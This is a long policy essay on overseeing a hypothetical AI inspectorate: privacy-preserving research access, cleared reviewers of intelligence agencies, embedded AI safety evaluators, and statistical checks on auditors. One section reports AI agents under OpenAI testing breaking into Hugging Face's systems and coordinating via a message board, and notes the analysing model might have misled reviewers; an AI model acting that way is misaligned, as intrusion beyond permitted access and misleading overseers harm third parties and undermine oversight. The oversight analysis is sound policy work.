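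In all, four researchers queried Dailymotion's and LinkedIn's logs of how users had interacted with recommendations, according to OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. They received statistics with random noise added (differential privacy), and each company set the limit on how much the researchers could learn. Twitter helped launch the initiative, and Beers and Toner mention a similar collaboration there, but OpenMined lists installations of the software only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn.

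OpenMined concludes that privacy, security and trade secrets are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. That conclusion is too strong, because by OpenMined's own account the software wasn't yet ready for trials on private data without its help. The companies could also refuse any question. The Dailymotion result may well be right, but the company had agreed to the question beforehand, and readers can't tell which questions it would have refused. Beers and Toner want laws that would require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

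Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and can protect the data. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

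The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The European Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Article 40 covers platforms, not the authorities that supervise them, so researchers can't use it to get access to the EU AI Office's files.

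### Is "safe" too vague?

In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue that the Five Safes has no objective standard for telling safe from unsafe. An organisation can declare its data safe even if anyone with a second dataset could identify the people in it. The framework doesn't favour strong technical protection over weak, and its users tend to assess the risk only once, although the risk grows as other data become public.

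Culnane and colleagues also argue against the idea that one strict control can make up for a lax one. Supporters had compared the five dimensions to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, but they compare them to a house of cards, where one failure can bring down the rest. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project, get approval and then record the screen while working from home. The controls on projects and settings both fail because the judgement about the person was wrong. Staff sometimes betray even intelligence agencies, which spend far more on vetting than universities can.

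Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, reply that this criticism treats "safe" as an absolute standard, which it was never meant to be. They also defend the framework's reliance on judgement. There is no unit for how appropriate a project is, and although software can calculate the risk of identification precisely, the result depends on guesses about an attacker's motives, time and prior knowledge. They think the lack of a score is a strength because people have to gather evidence and agree on a decision. They admit that organisations can use the framework as a box-ticking exercise, and they call one government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

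The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the dimensions depend on one another. Desai and colleagues made independence their first principle, but they meant that an office should consider each question separately before judging the whole. Green and Ritchie, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, accept that the risk from a researcher depends on the computer system and vice versa.

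Green and Ritchie make the stronger argument about measurement, but their defence works best when the people judging proposals have little stake in what the research finds. ONS has no obvious reason to care whether children who change schools earn less, whereas the Inspectorate would be judging proposals to investigate itself.

### The Inspectorate's 200 files

Researchers could study the Inspectorate's even-handedness without seeing the dangerous material in its files. The Inspectorate could prepare a table with one row for each of its 200 inspections, giving the state, a code for the developer, the length of the visit, the number of files opened, the seriousness of any failings and the outcome. Each row should point to the matching commitment in the public log. If the Inspectorate left out an embarrassing inspection, the researchers would find a commitment in the log with no matching row.

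| Question | What statistics could show |
|---|---|
| Do some states' developers get more visits than their computing power would suggest? | Whether there is a gap, but not whether inspectors had good reasons for it |
| Do inspectors search more widely in some states? | A moderate difference, since there are 200 cases |
| Do similar failings lead to suspension equally often? | Only a very large difference, since there are 12 orders |
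| Does the director refuse requests for orders more often for some states? | Very little, since she refused only 3 of 15 |
| Was a particular suspension justified? | Nothing; someone has to read the file |

Suppose 50 of the inspections were in State A, and the number of files opened has a standard deviation of 20, which is a measure of how much it varies between visits. The difference between the average for State A and the average elsewhere then has a standard error of

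20 × √(1/50 + 1/150) ≈ 3.3 files.

A gap of seven files would be hard to attribute to chance. In practice the researchers would want a wider gap, because repeated visits to one developer tend to resemble each other.

Suspensions are harder to study. Suppose inspectors found serious failings in 40 of the 200 inspections, 10 of them in State A, and every suspension order followed one of these findings. State A's developers received 5 orders and the others 7:

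| | Suspended | Not suspended |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 5 | 5 |
| Other states | 7 | 23 |

Chance could explain the worrying gap between 50 percent and 23 percent. If the 12 orders had fallen at random among the 40 cases, State A would have received five or more about 12 percent of the time. Researchers could pool several years of cases for a better test, provided the rules hadn't changed over that period.

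The statistics also depend on how inspectors rate failings. If they call the same lapse "serious" in State A and "minor" in State B, the numbers can show equal treatment where there was none. To test for this, someone with access to the files could remove the names and have a second person rate a sample without knowing the state.

### Twenty companies are easy to recognise

Removing names would do little to hide the identities of the 20 developers, although it protects pupils fairly well because there are millions of them. Five yes-or-no facts can distinguish up to 32 companies, and a researcher who knows the industry would recognise many developers from their state and the date of a well-known suspension. The Inspectorate should assume that researchers will know which company each row describes, and choose and train them accordingly.

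The normal rules for outputs would also block the release of most useful findings. Three of the four numbers in the suspension table are below 10, and any split of the 12 orders into two groups would leave at least one group with fewer than 10. Under the Digital Economy Act, the British law behind much of this research, schools and other corporate bodies count as data subjects, so researchers may not identify them either. A similar rule at the Inspectorate would forbid any statement about a recognisable developer.

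A regression coefficient seems to offer a way round the minimum count. The Department for Education's policy lets regression results out if, among other conditions, they have more than 10 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of cases minus the number of quantities estimated. A simple model of the 40 cases has 38. It would report how much higher the odds of suspension were in State A:

(5 ÷ 5) / (7 ÷ 23) ≈ 3.3.

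Suppose a reader knows that there were 12 orders in total, with 10 serious findings in State A and 30 elsewhere. If State A had received four orders, the ratio would be 1.8, and with six it would be 6.0. Only five orders give 3.3, so the reader can reconstruct the whole table. With so few cases, a checker can't approve a result based only on its type.

The researchers could instead publish their conclusion in words at first. They might say that State A's developers were more likely to face suspension, but that chance could explain the difference. They could publish the exact table after two years, when the Inspectorate releases its orders by state anyway.

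### Letting the Inspectorate choose its critics

One of the harder questions about approval, according to Desai and colleagues, is whether a data owner should allow a project whose results might be critical of the owner. For an oversight body, such projects are the main reason to admit researchers.

Suppose the Inspectorate receives 25 applications and refuses five. The 80 percent approval rate would hide a problem if those five were the only applications about favouritism. The Inspectorate could also approve all 25 and then withhold awkward tables on the grounds that they risk breaching confidentiality. Some refusals would be justified, but outsiders couldn't tell which. Researchers who hope to return might also soften their conclusions without being asked.

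An outside panel should therefore decide on applications. Britain's panel is a useful but imperfect model. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) requires an independent chair, at least six independent members and at least three members from government bodies that supply data. But in the British system, the data owner should normally approve a project before the panel considers it. If the Inspectorate copied that sequence, critical proposals might never reach the panel. It would be better to follow the Digital Services Act and let the Inspectorate object only on stated security grounds, with the panel deciding whether the objection holds.

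The panel also needs people who understand the subject. The British panel reviewed its own skills and found apparent gaps in business and economics, though members wondered whether the survey had grouped the subjects badly, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025). The Inspectorate's panel would need AI experts who don't work for any of the 20 developers. Bodies outside the Inspectorate, such as the eight states' science academies, could appoint them.

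A public register would make selective refusals easier to spot. The UK Statistics Authority lists accredited projects, their researchers and the data they use in its *Public Registers* (2026), and it promises to publish a summary of rejected applications with reasons. The summary may miss some unsuccessful applications, because ONS reviewers send queries until an application meets the criteria, and an applicant can give up before then. The Inspectorate's register should include withdrawn and stalled applications, and every result its checkers blocked, with the reason. Applicants should be able to appeal against the decision itself, whereas the British panel hears appeals only about procedure.

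In 2022 ONS allowed five working days to check an output, but the count restarted whenever a researcher answered a query, so a hostile checker could delay release for months by asking more questions. The Inspectorate could have ten weeks to comment on an application and five working days to check an output, with one round of queries for each. If it missed the application deadline, the panel would decide without its comments. An independent checker would take over any output the Inspectorate had not checked in time. Automatic release would be too risky because nobody can recall a published table.

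The Inspectorate should also follow OpenSAFELY in publishing its code and a log of runs, but delay publication if a research question might reveal a current investigation to a developer. The independent checker should see the tables without the paper's conclusions, so that only the risk of disclosure can affect the decision.

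## Appointing cleared people to inspect on the public's behalf

A table of inspections can show that one state's developers receive more suspension orders than others, but someone has to read the files to judge whether a particular order was justified. The public can't read them, so governments appoint cleared intermediaries, people with security clearance who see the secrets and report to those without it. Democracies have long used such intermediaries to supervise intelligence agencies, with mixed results.

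### Five kinds of reviewer

The main forms differ in who controls the reviewer's job, clearance and money. The table gives one British and four American examples.

| Reviewer | Appointment and dismissal | Clearance and money | Access and power to compel | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee: US Senate intelligence committee | Party leaders in the Senate choose the members | Senators need no clearance, but their staff do; the Senate pays | Agencies must keep it informed; it can issue subpoenas (binding demands for evidence) | It can vote to release a secret; if the president objects, the full Senate decides |
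| Inspector general: US Justice Department | The president appoints with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | The executive clears; Congress sets the budget | The department's records, and subpoenas for outside documents; the attorney general can block some security inquiries but must tell Congress | Public reports, after officials remove classified passages |
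| Judicial commissioner: UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister appoints a senior judge for three years, renewable; early dismissal normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament | The government vets the staff; the Home Office pays | The agencies must hand over whatever the commissioner requests | The prime minister publishes the annual report and may remove passages after consulting the commissioner |
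| Court-appointed advocate: US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The court keeps a pool of lawyers and picks one for a case | The executive clears; the court may pay | The application and whatever else the court considers relevant; no power to compel | None of the advocate's own; the court's opinion may appear later with deletions |
| Independent board: US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president appoints five members with the Senate's consent, at most three from one party, for six years; the law doesn't say whether he may dismiss them early | The executive clears; Congress sets the budget | Executive agencies' records; it can ask the attorney general to subpoena others | Unclassified reports, including members' dissents |

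In most of these cases, the government under review decides who gets clearance. Senators get access by winning an election, but they depend on cleared staff to read most of the files.

### What MI5 did not tell the commissioner

Britain's commissioner has strong powers on paper. Agencies must provide any document he asks for, and judges in his office approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. In February 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the first commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, about serious problems in one of its main computer environments. MI5 could not be sure who had copied intercepted material there, or whether staff had deleted it when the law required.

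MI5 had known about the problems for years. Fulford wrote that he could not reconcile what MI5 had known at the time with the assurances it had given the judges, who relied on them when approving warrants. He put MI5's handling of the data into what he called "special measures", with closer inspection before further approvals. The public first learned of the matter from a short ministerial statement in May 2019, and most of the detail came out through a lawsuit by Liberty, a civil liberties group. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5's serious failings went back to late 2014, so Fulford's predecessors had missed them too.

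A right to demand any document didn't help while nobody outside MI5 knew which document to ask for. The commissioner learned of the problem because MI5 eventually told him. A reviewer with engineers of her own could instead choose which systems to examine. Suppose the Inspectorate keeps its case files on 40 systems, and 4 of them break the deletion rules. If the reviewer's engineers pick 10 at random, the chance that they hit at least one bad system is

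1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70 percent.

A second, independent draw the next year raises this to 91 percent. If the Inspectorate picks the 10 systems, the chance may be zero.

### Advocates before the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in the US. It used to hear only from the government. Since 2015 it has had to appoint an outside advocate when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate.

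In 2018 the court asked such advocates to examine the FBI's rules for searching communications collected under Section 702. They argued that the FBI was breaking the law by not recording which searches concerned Americans. The court agreed, a higher court upheld that part of the decision in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules. The yearly counts of searches for Americans depend on these records, so this change also helped people who would never see the files.

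An advocate can do much less about factual errors. In 2016 and 2017 the same court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without appointing an advocate. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. An advocate who had read only the applications would probably have missed most of them, because the evidence that revealed them was in the FBI's files. The inspector general could read those files and question the agents.

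The Inspectorate could use both kinds of reviewer. When it asks the outside court for a warrant, the developer can't be there because the visit is meant to be a surprise, so an advocate could argue the developer's side if the request stretches the rules. Another reviewer would later compare a sample of warrant applications with what the Inspectorate knew.

### Two senators who could not say what they knew

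Ron Wyden and Mark Udall sat on the Senate intelligence committee. In May 2011 they warned the Senate that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a 2001 security law, far more broadly than its text suggested. Wyden said that when Americans found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Secrecy rules prevented him from saying what the interpretation was.

Two years later, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked a court order, and the public learned that the government had been using the law to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme.

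The senators could have disclosed the programme themselves, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the Senate could have punished them, and they would probably have lost access to later secrets. Formal release required a majority vote of the committee, and most of their colleagues supported the programme.

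Their warning was accurate, but voters could do little with it because they couldn't tell whether the senators had found a serious abuse or merely lost a legal argument. A reviewer's right to dissent is therefore of little use if she can tell the public only that she disagrees. She must also be allowed to explain how the Inspectorate interprets the law, even when the facts of each case stay secret.

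### Removing the reviewer

In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded by three votes to two that the phone-records programme lacked a proper legal basis. It had found no case involving a threat to the US in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The two dissenting members published their reasons, so readers could compare the arguments.

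In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three to make formal decisions. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law that created the board gives members six-year terms but does not explicitly limit dismissal. In May 2025 a federal judge inferred such a limit from the board's purpose and structure and ruled the dismissals unlawful. That summer an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

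Clearer wording might not have been enough. In January 2025 Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice that the law expressly requires. In September 2025 a judge found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, reasoning that he could give notice and dismiss them again.

A government can also stop a review without dismissing anyone, by denying the reviewers clearance. In 2006 the Justice Department's internal ethics office began to examine the department lawyers who had approved warrantless wiretapping, but it had to close the inquiry because its investigators could not get clearance for the programme. The attorney general later testified that President George W. Bush had himself decided to deny them clearance. The office reopened the inquiry in 2007, after a new attorney general took over and its staff received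 clearances. Rules that protect reviewers from dismissal therefore have to protect their access to clearance as well.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Outside reviewers in AI examine companies, as the Inspectorate does. The Inspectorate's own reviewer would examine the Inspectorate, a public authority, and could ask why it suspended one developer and spared another. Reviewing companies well is not enough to fill that role. But company reviewers negotiate over the same things, including access, interviews and deletions, and their recent terms are unusually well documented.

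In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The three had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, after they noted in their drafts that the data had gaps (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

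They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. The company had proposed one of them, which was whether the security test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, though the answer might have shifted some blame away from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the dates the review would cover. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

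METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder summarised the list, which can be set beside what the three reviewers got:

| What METR said investigators need | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
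| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Talks with nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a broader search. They tested this set by drawing 100 random messages from a board the agents had used to communicate and looking for the transcript where an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

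This was a good check for missing records, because it compared two sources. But OpenAI had supplied both, and the reviewers couldn't search its systems directly. They also relied on the company's word that it had not edited the transcripts, although they saw no sign that it had.

The three reviewers also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of the material, because they couldn't read it all in six days. Some of the misbehaving agents ran on the same model. The reviewers found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its computing services for free.

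OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the reviewers' public report. It also limited that report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the reviewers could always describe the scope and terms of their work. The public report states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The Inspectorate's reviewer should include a similar statement, since it takes almost no effort and lets readers know whether a deletion matters.

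### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Negotiations over publication were difficult. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

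Anthropic announced its first employee-like arrangement on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for risks or unwanted behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

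| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Material | Most internal systems that risk teams use, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and their results |
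| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; assessors can ask for others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No company veto; deletions only in narrow categories set beforehand | Two reports; OpenAI may request deletions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

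METR also has an agreement to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this scope narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will publish some findings.

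OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee with something worrying to report would have to expect the company to hear of it.

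The rules also strictly limit what Apollo may repeat. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This helps keep rumours out of the report, but it also means that some true statements will reach readers only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

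OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks the four groups are good choices, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By contrast, METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish on Anthropic's practices.

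Employees may hesitate to speak even where the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Such fear would hamper a reviewer who depends on interviews.

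Anthropic's terms are better, but the company still sets them. It has three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements and says that evaluators should not hold Anthropic equity. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue against such outside business ties.

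Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or set their terms, and the examiners can draw on a regulator's legal powers. Embedded evaluators have only the powers their contract gives them. An Illinois law will partly narrow this gap from January 2028 by requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research, though the developer will still hire the auditor.

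### Needing to be invited back

A reviewer can be captured by an organisation whose permission it needs, though this is less obvious than when it takes the organisation's money. In August 2026, METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it reviews. But it still needs their permission, and a company that dislikes a report can decline the next review.

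METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with several companies, that the need for good relationships influenced both the design and smaller judgements. It let companies leave the exercise silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting deletions and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. Wijk and colleagues likewise say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected how they drafted the report and negotiated deletions, though they stand by their conclusions.

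METR has disagreed in public despite depending on AI companies. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Anthropic later gave METR more access. That is encouraging, but Anthropic published the report knowing that METR would review it, and a company with more to hide could have chosen not to invite anyone. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided because no uniform rules protect the evaluators.

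The person who reviews the Inspectorate should never need its invitation. Her funding and access have to come from a law or treaty, and the Inspectorate should have no say in whether she returns.

### A reviewer for the Inspectorate

These cases suggest the following terms, which the eight states would write into the agreement that created the Inspectorate:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Senior judges of the eight states nominate; at least six states approve |
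| Term | Seven years, not renewable |
| Dismissal | Only after a panel of judges finds serious misconduct or incapacity |
| Money | A fixed share of the Inspectorate's budget, which the states pay directly to the reviewer |
| Staff | Her own lawyers, engineers and AI specialists, with their own computers and analysis tools |
| Access | All records and live systems, on site and remotely, without notice; she may also join inspections |
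| Interviews | Any employee, in private and without telling managers |
| Power to compel | Binding demands to the Inspectorate; court orders for developers' records |
| Publication | Two reports a year, and special reports whenever she chooses |
| Dissent | She may publish her disagreement, with reasons, and so may any deputy who disagrees with her |

She would need to read only some of the files. In the earlier example, inspectors found serious failings in 40 of 200 inspections, and 12 of those 40 led to suspension. She should read all 40 files, since the decisions not to suspend could be as biased as the suspensions. She should also read 40 of the other 160, chosen at random. If inspectors had wrongly rated eight of the 160 as minor, she would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. At two working days a file, the 80 files would take 160 days, which two people could manage in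 a year alongside other work.

Live access to the Inspectorate's systems matters because a file can be complete and still wrong. It lets an engineer compare the list of files that inspectors opened with the computer's own record. Access should be read-only, so that nobody can later accuse the reviewer of altering evidence, and the system should log what her staff open.

Deletions need the most detailed rules. Suppose the reviewer concludes that the seventh suspension order was unjustified and sends a draft to the Inspectorate on 1 March. The Inspectorate then has 30 days to correct factual errors and request deletions. For each deletion, it must identify the passage, choose a reason from a list set in law, explain the harm and give the deletion an expiry date. The list would include hazardous test content, unrepaired security flaws, intelligence sources and trade secrets, but not embarrassment.

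If she rejects a request, a panel of three cleared judges decides within 20 working days, and either side can appeal once to a larger panel. She still publishes the rest of the report on 31 March, with the disputed passages blacked out, so the Inspectorate can't delay it by arguing about one paragraph. Each gap is marked with the category and whether the missing passage affects her conclusion. She can also say she thinks the deletion was unjustified, as METR can at Anthropic.

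On the day of publication she also logs a separate commitment to each deleted passage. She opens each commitment when that deletion expires, so anyone can check that she has not rewritten the passage. A single commitment to the whole report would be simpler, but nobody could check it until the last deletion expired, possibly decades later.

The law should also list a few statements that nobody can delete: that the Inspectorate refused access, that the reviewer disagrees with a conclusion, and that the Inspectorate reads a rule more broadly than the published text suggests. In the last case the panel, which Wyden and Udall did not have, should also have to publish the interpretation unless it finds that doing so would create a specific danger.

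A reviewer who follows this procedure, and any employee who speaks to her, should be immune from prosecution under the secrecy laws of all eight states. If one state were left out, people living there would still have reason to fear prosecution. A reviewer who publishes a secret outside the procedure would be subject to the ordinary law. If the judges wrongly suppressed something important, she would still face the senators' choice between staying silent and breaking the rules.

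Withdrawing her clearance should require the same kind of decision as dismissing her. A state that thinks she has become a security risk could ask the judges to suspend her access, and they would have to rule within ten days. Until then, she would lose access only to the material the complaint concerned. Two deputies with clearances from different states would continue her work, so no state could end an inquiry by removing one person.

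The reviewer's independence also depends on where she worked before and where she goes next. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions between industry and auditing, along with full disclosure of financial relationships. A sensible rule would bar the reviewer and her senior staff from working for the Inspectorate or any of its 20 developers for two years before and after the job. This would shrink the pool of candidates, because many of the people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. The states would have to pay salaries high enough to make the two years afterwards bearable, and they could relax the rule for junior engineers who stayed away from cases involving a former employer.

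## Checking the auditors

The Inspectorate checks the AI developers, and the reviewer checks the Inspectorate. Both auditors see secrets that the public can't, so someone has to check them too, which is the recursive oversight problem again. To check an auditor, the checker redoes a sample of the auditor's work, looks for reasons the auditor might have been lenient with anyone, and compares the auditor's records with evidence that the auditor did not create.

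A completed checklist shows only that an auditor ticked the boxes, so redoing the work means having a second team rate the developer's failings from the original evidence, preferably before it sees the auditor's rating. To test the auditor's independence, the team asks who paid her, who could dismiss her, what shares she owns, and where she worked before and hopes to work next.

### Drawing 30 files from 200

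Suppose a second team has time to redo 30 of the year's 200 inspection files, and 10 of the 200 are faulty. The team finds nothing only if all ten are among the 170 files it leaves unread. Its chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191) ≈ 81 percent.

If only one file is faulty, the chance is 30/200, or 15 percent. To raise the chance to 95 percent, the team would have to redo 51 files in the first case and 190 in the second.

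These figures assume that the team recognises the fault in every faulty file it reads. If it recognises only 70 percent of them, the 81 percent falls to about 68. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than people tend to think, because even if 17 of the 200 files were faulty, a draw of 30 would miss all of them about 6 percent of the time.

The Inspectorate must not draw the sample, since it may know which files are bad and could leave them out. It also shouldn't learn early which files were chosen, or it could spend the week before the visit coaching the inspectors concerned. The second team may have its own reasons to pick easy files, such as hoping for another contract. A safer method is for each of the eight states' witnesses to commit to a random number. They then reveal their numbers together, and the sum determines which files the team reads.

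Random draws are likely to miss a single serious fault, so the team also needs to pick some files based on warning signs. These could include a complaint from a developer's employee, an unusually short visit or an inspector who later joined the company. Suppose 25 files have such signs, and there is a 60 percent chance that the one faulty file is among them. If the team redoes 15 of these files and 15 drawn at random from all the remaining files, marked or not, its chance of finding the fault rises from 15 to about 41 percent.

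The team should report the two groups separately, because only the random group can support an estimate for the whole year. If the team finds faults in 5 of the 15 targeted files, that doesn't mean a third of all the Inspectorate's files are faulty. The random group also covers inspectors who have learned which warning signs to avoid.

### Starting outside the files

Sampling the files can't reveal an inspection that has no file. To find one, the team has to start from outside evidence, such as the signed receipts that developers hold or travel bills, and look for the matching file, as the financial auditor did with the warehouse's delivery notes. Suppose airlines and hotels billed the Inspectorate for 206 trips to developers, but it has only 200 inspection files. Some of the other six trips may have been training visits or cancelled inspections, but the Inspectorate has to explain each one.

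Matching two lists is quick, so the team can compare every bill with the files and use sampling only for redoing inspections, which is slow. The travel agent is also unlikely to know what the inspectors found, so it has little reason to hide a trip. But an inspector who takes the tram to a developer in her own city leaves no hotel bill, so the team needs more than one outside source.

### The American audit board

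Company auditors in the US already face a check of this kind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years.

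The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been right. The board picks most audits by risk and some at random (Thomson Reuters, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*), so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate for all audits. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) gives figures for mid-tier firms, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives them for brokerage audits.

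| Share of inspected audits with faults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| All company audits inspected | Nearly half | 39% | Not given |
| Audits of brokerage firms | Not given | Over 75% | 66% |

Kramer puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the four firms' fall from 20 to 8 percent. He suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) above it, dropped findings the inspectors had proposed. Accounting firms see a draft report and have 30 days to contest it. In 2025 all four reports had the same date, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, which could mean some firms won changes. Kramer admits this is speculation. The law keeps drafts and objections confidential, so outsiders can't check.

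Some evidence counts against Kramer's theory that the board did favours for the largest firms. Ho (2025), in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, reported that the board's acting chair had already described a fall in deficiencies, without giving its size, in September 2025, months before the new chair took office. In the final results, the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 percent, so the board was not lenient with every firm. That doesn't rule out the theory, which is about the largest firms. Kramer's odds also assume that the board chose audits in the same way in both years. If it picked fewer risky ones in 2025, the rate would have fallen without better auditing or favours.

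The board could settle much of this by publishing, for each firm, the number of findings in the draft and in the final report. The Inspectorate's reviewer could also log a cryptographic commitment to each draft finding, so that dropping one would leave a gap that a parliamentary committee could ask about.

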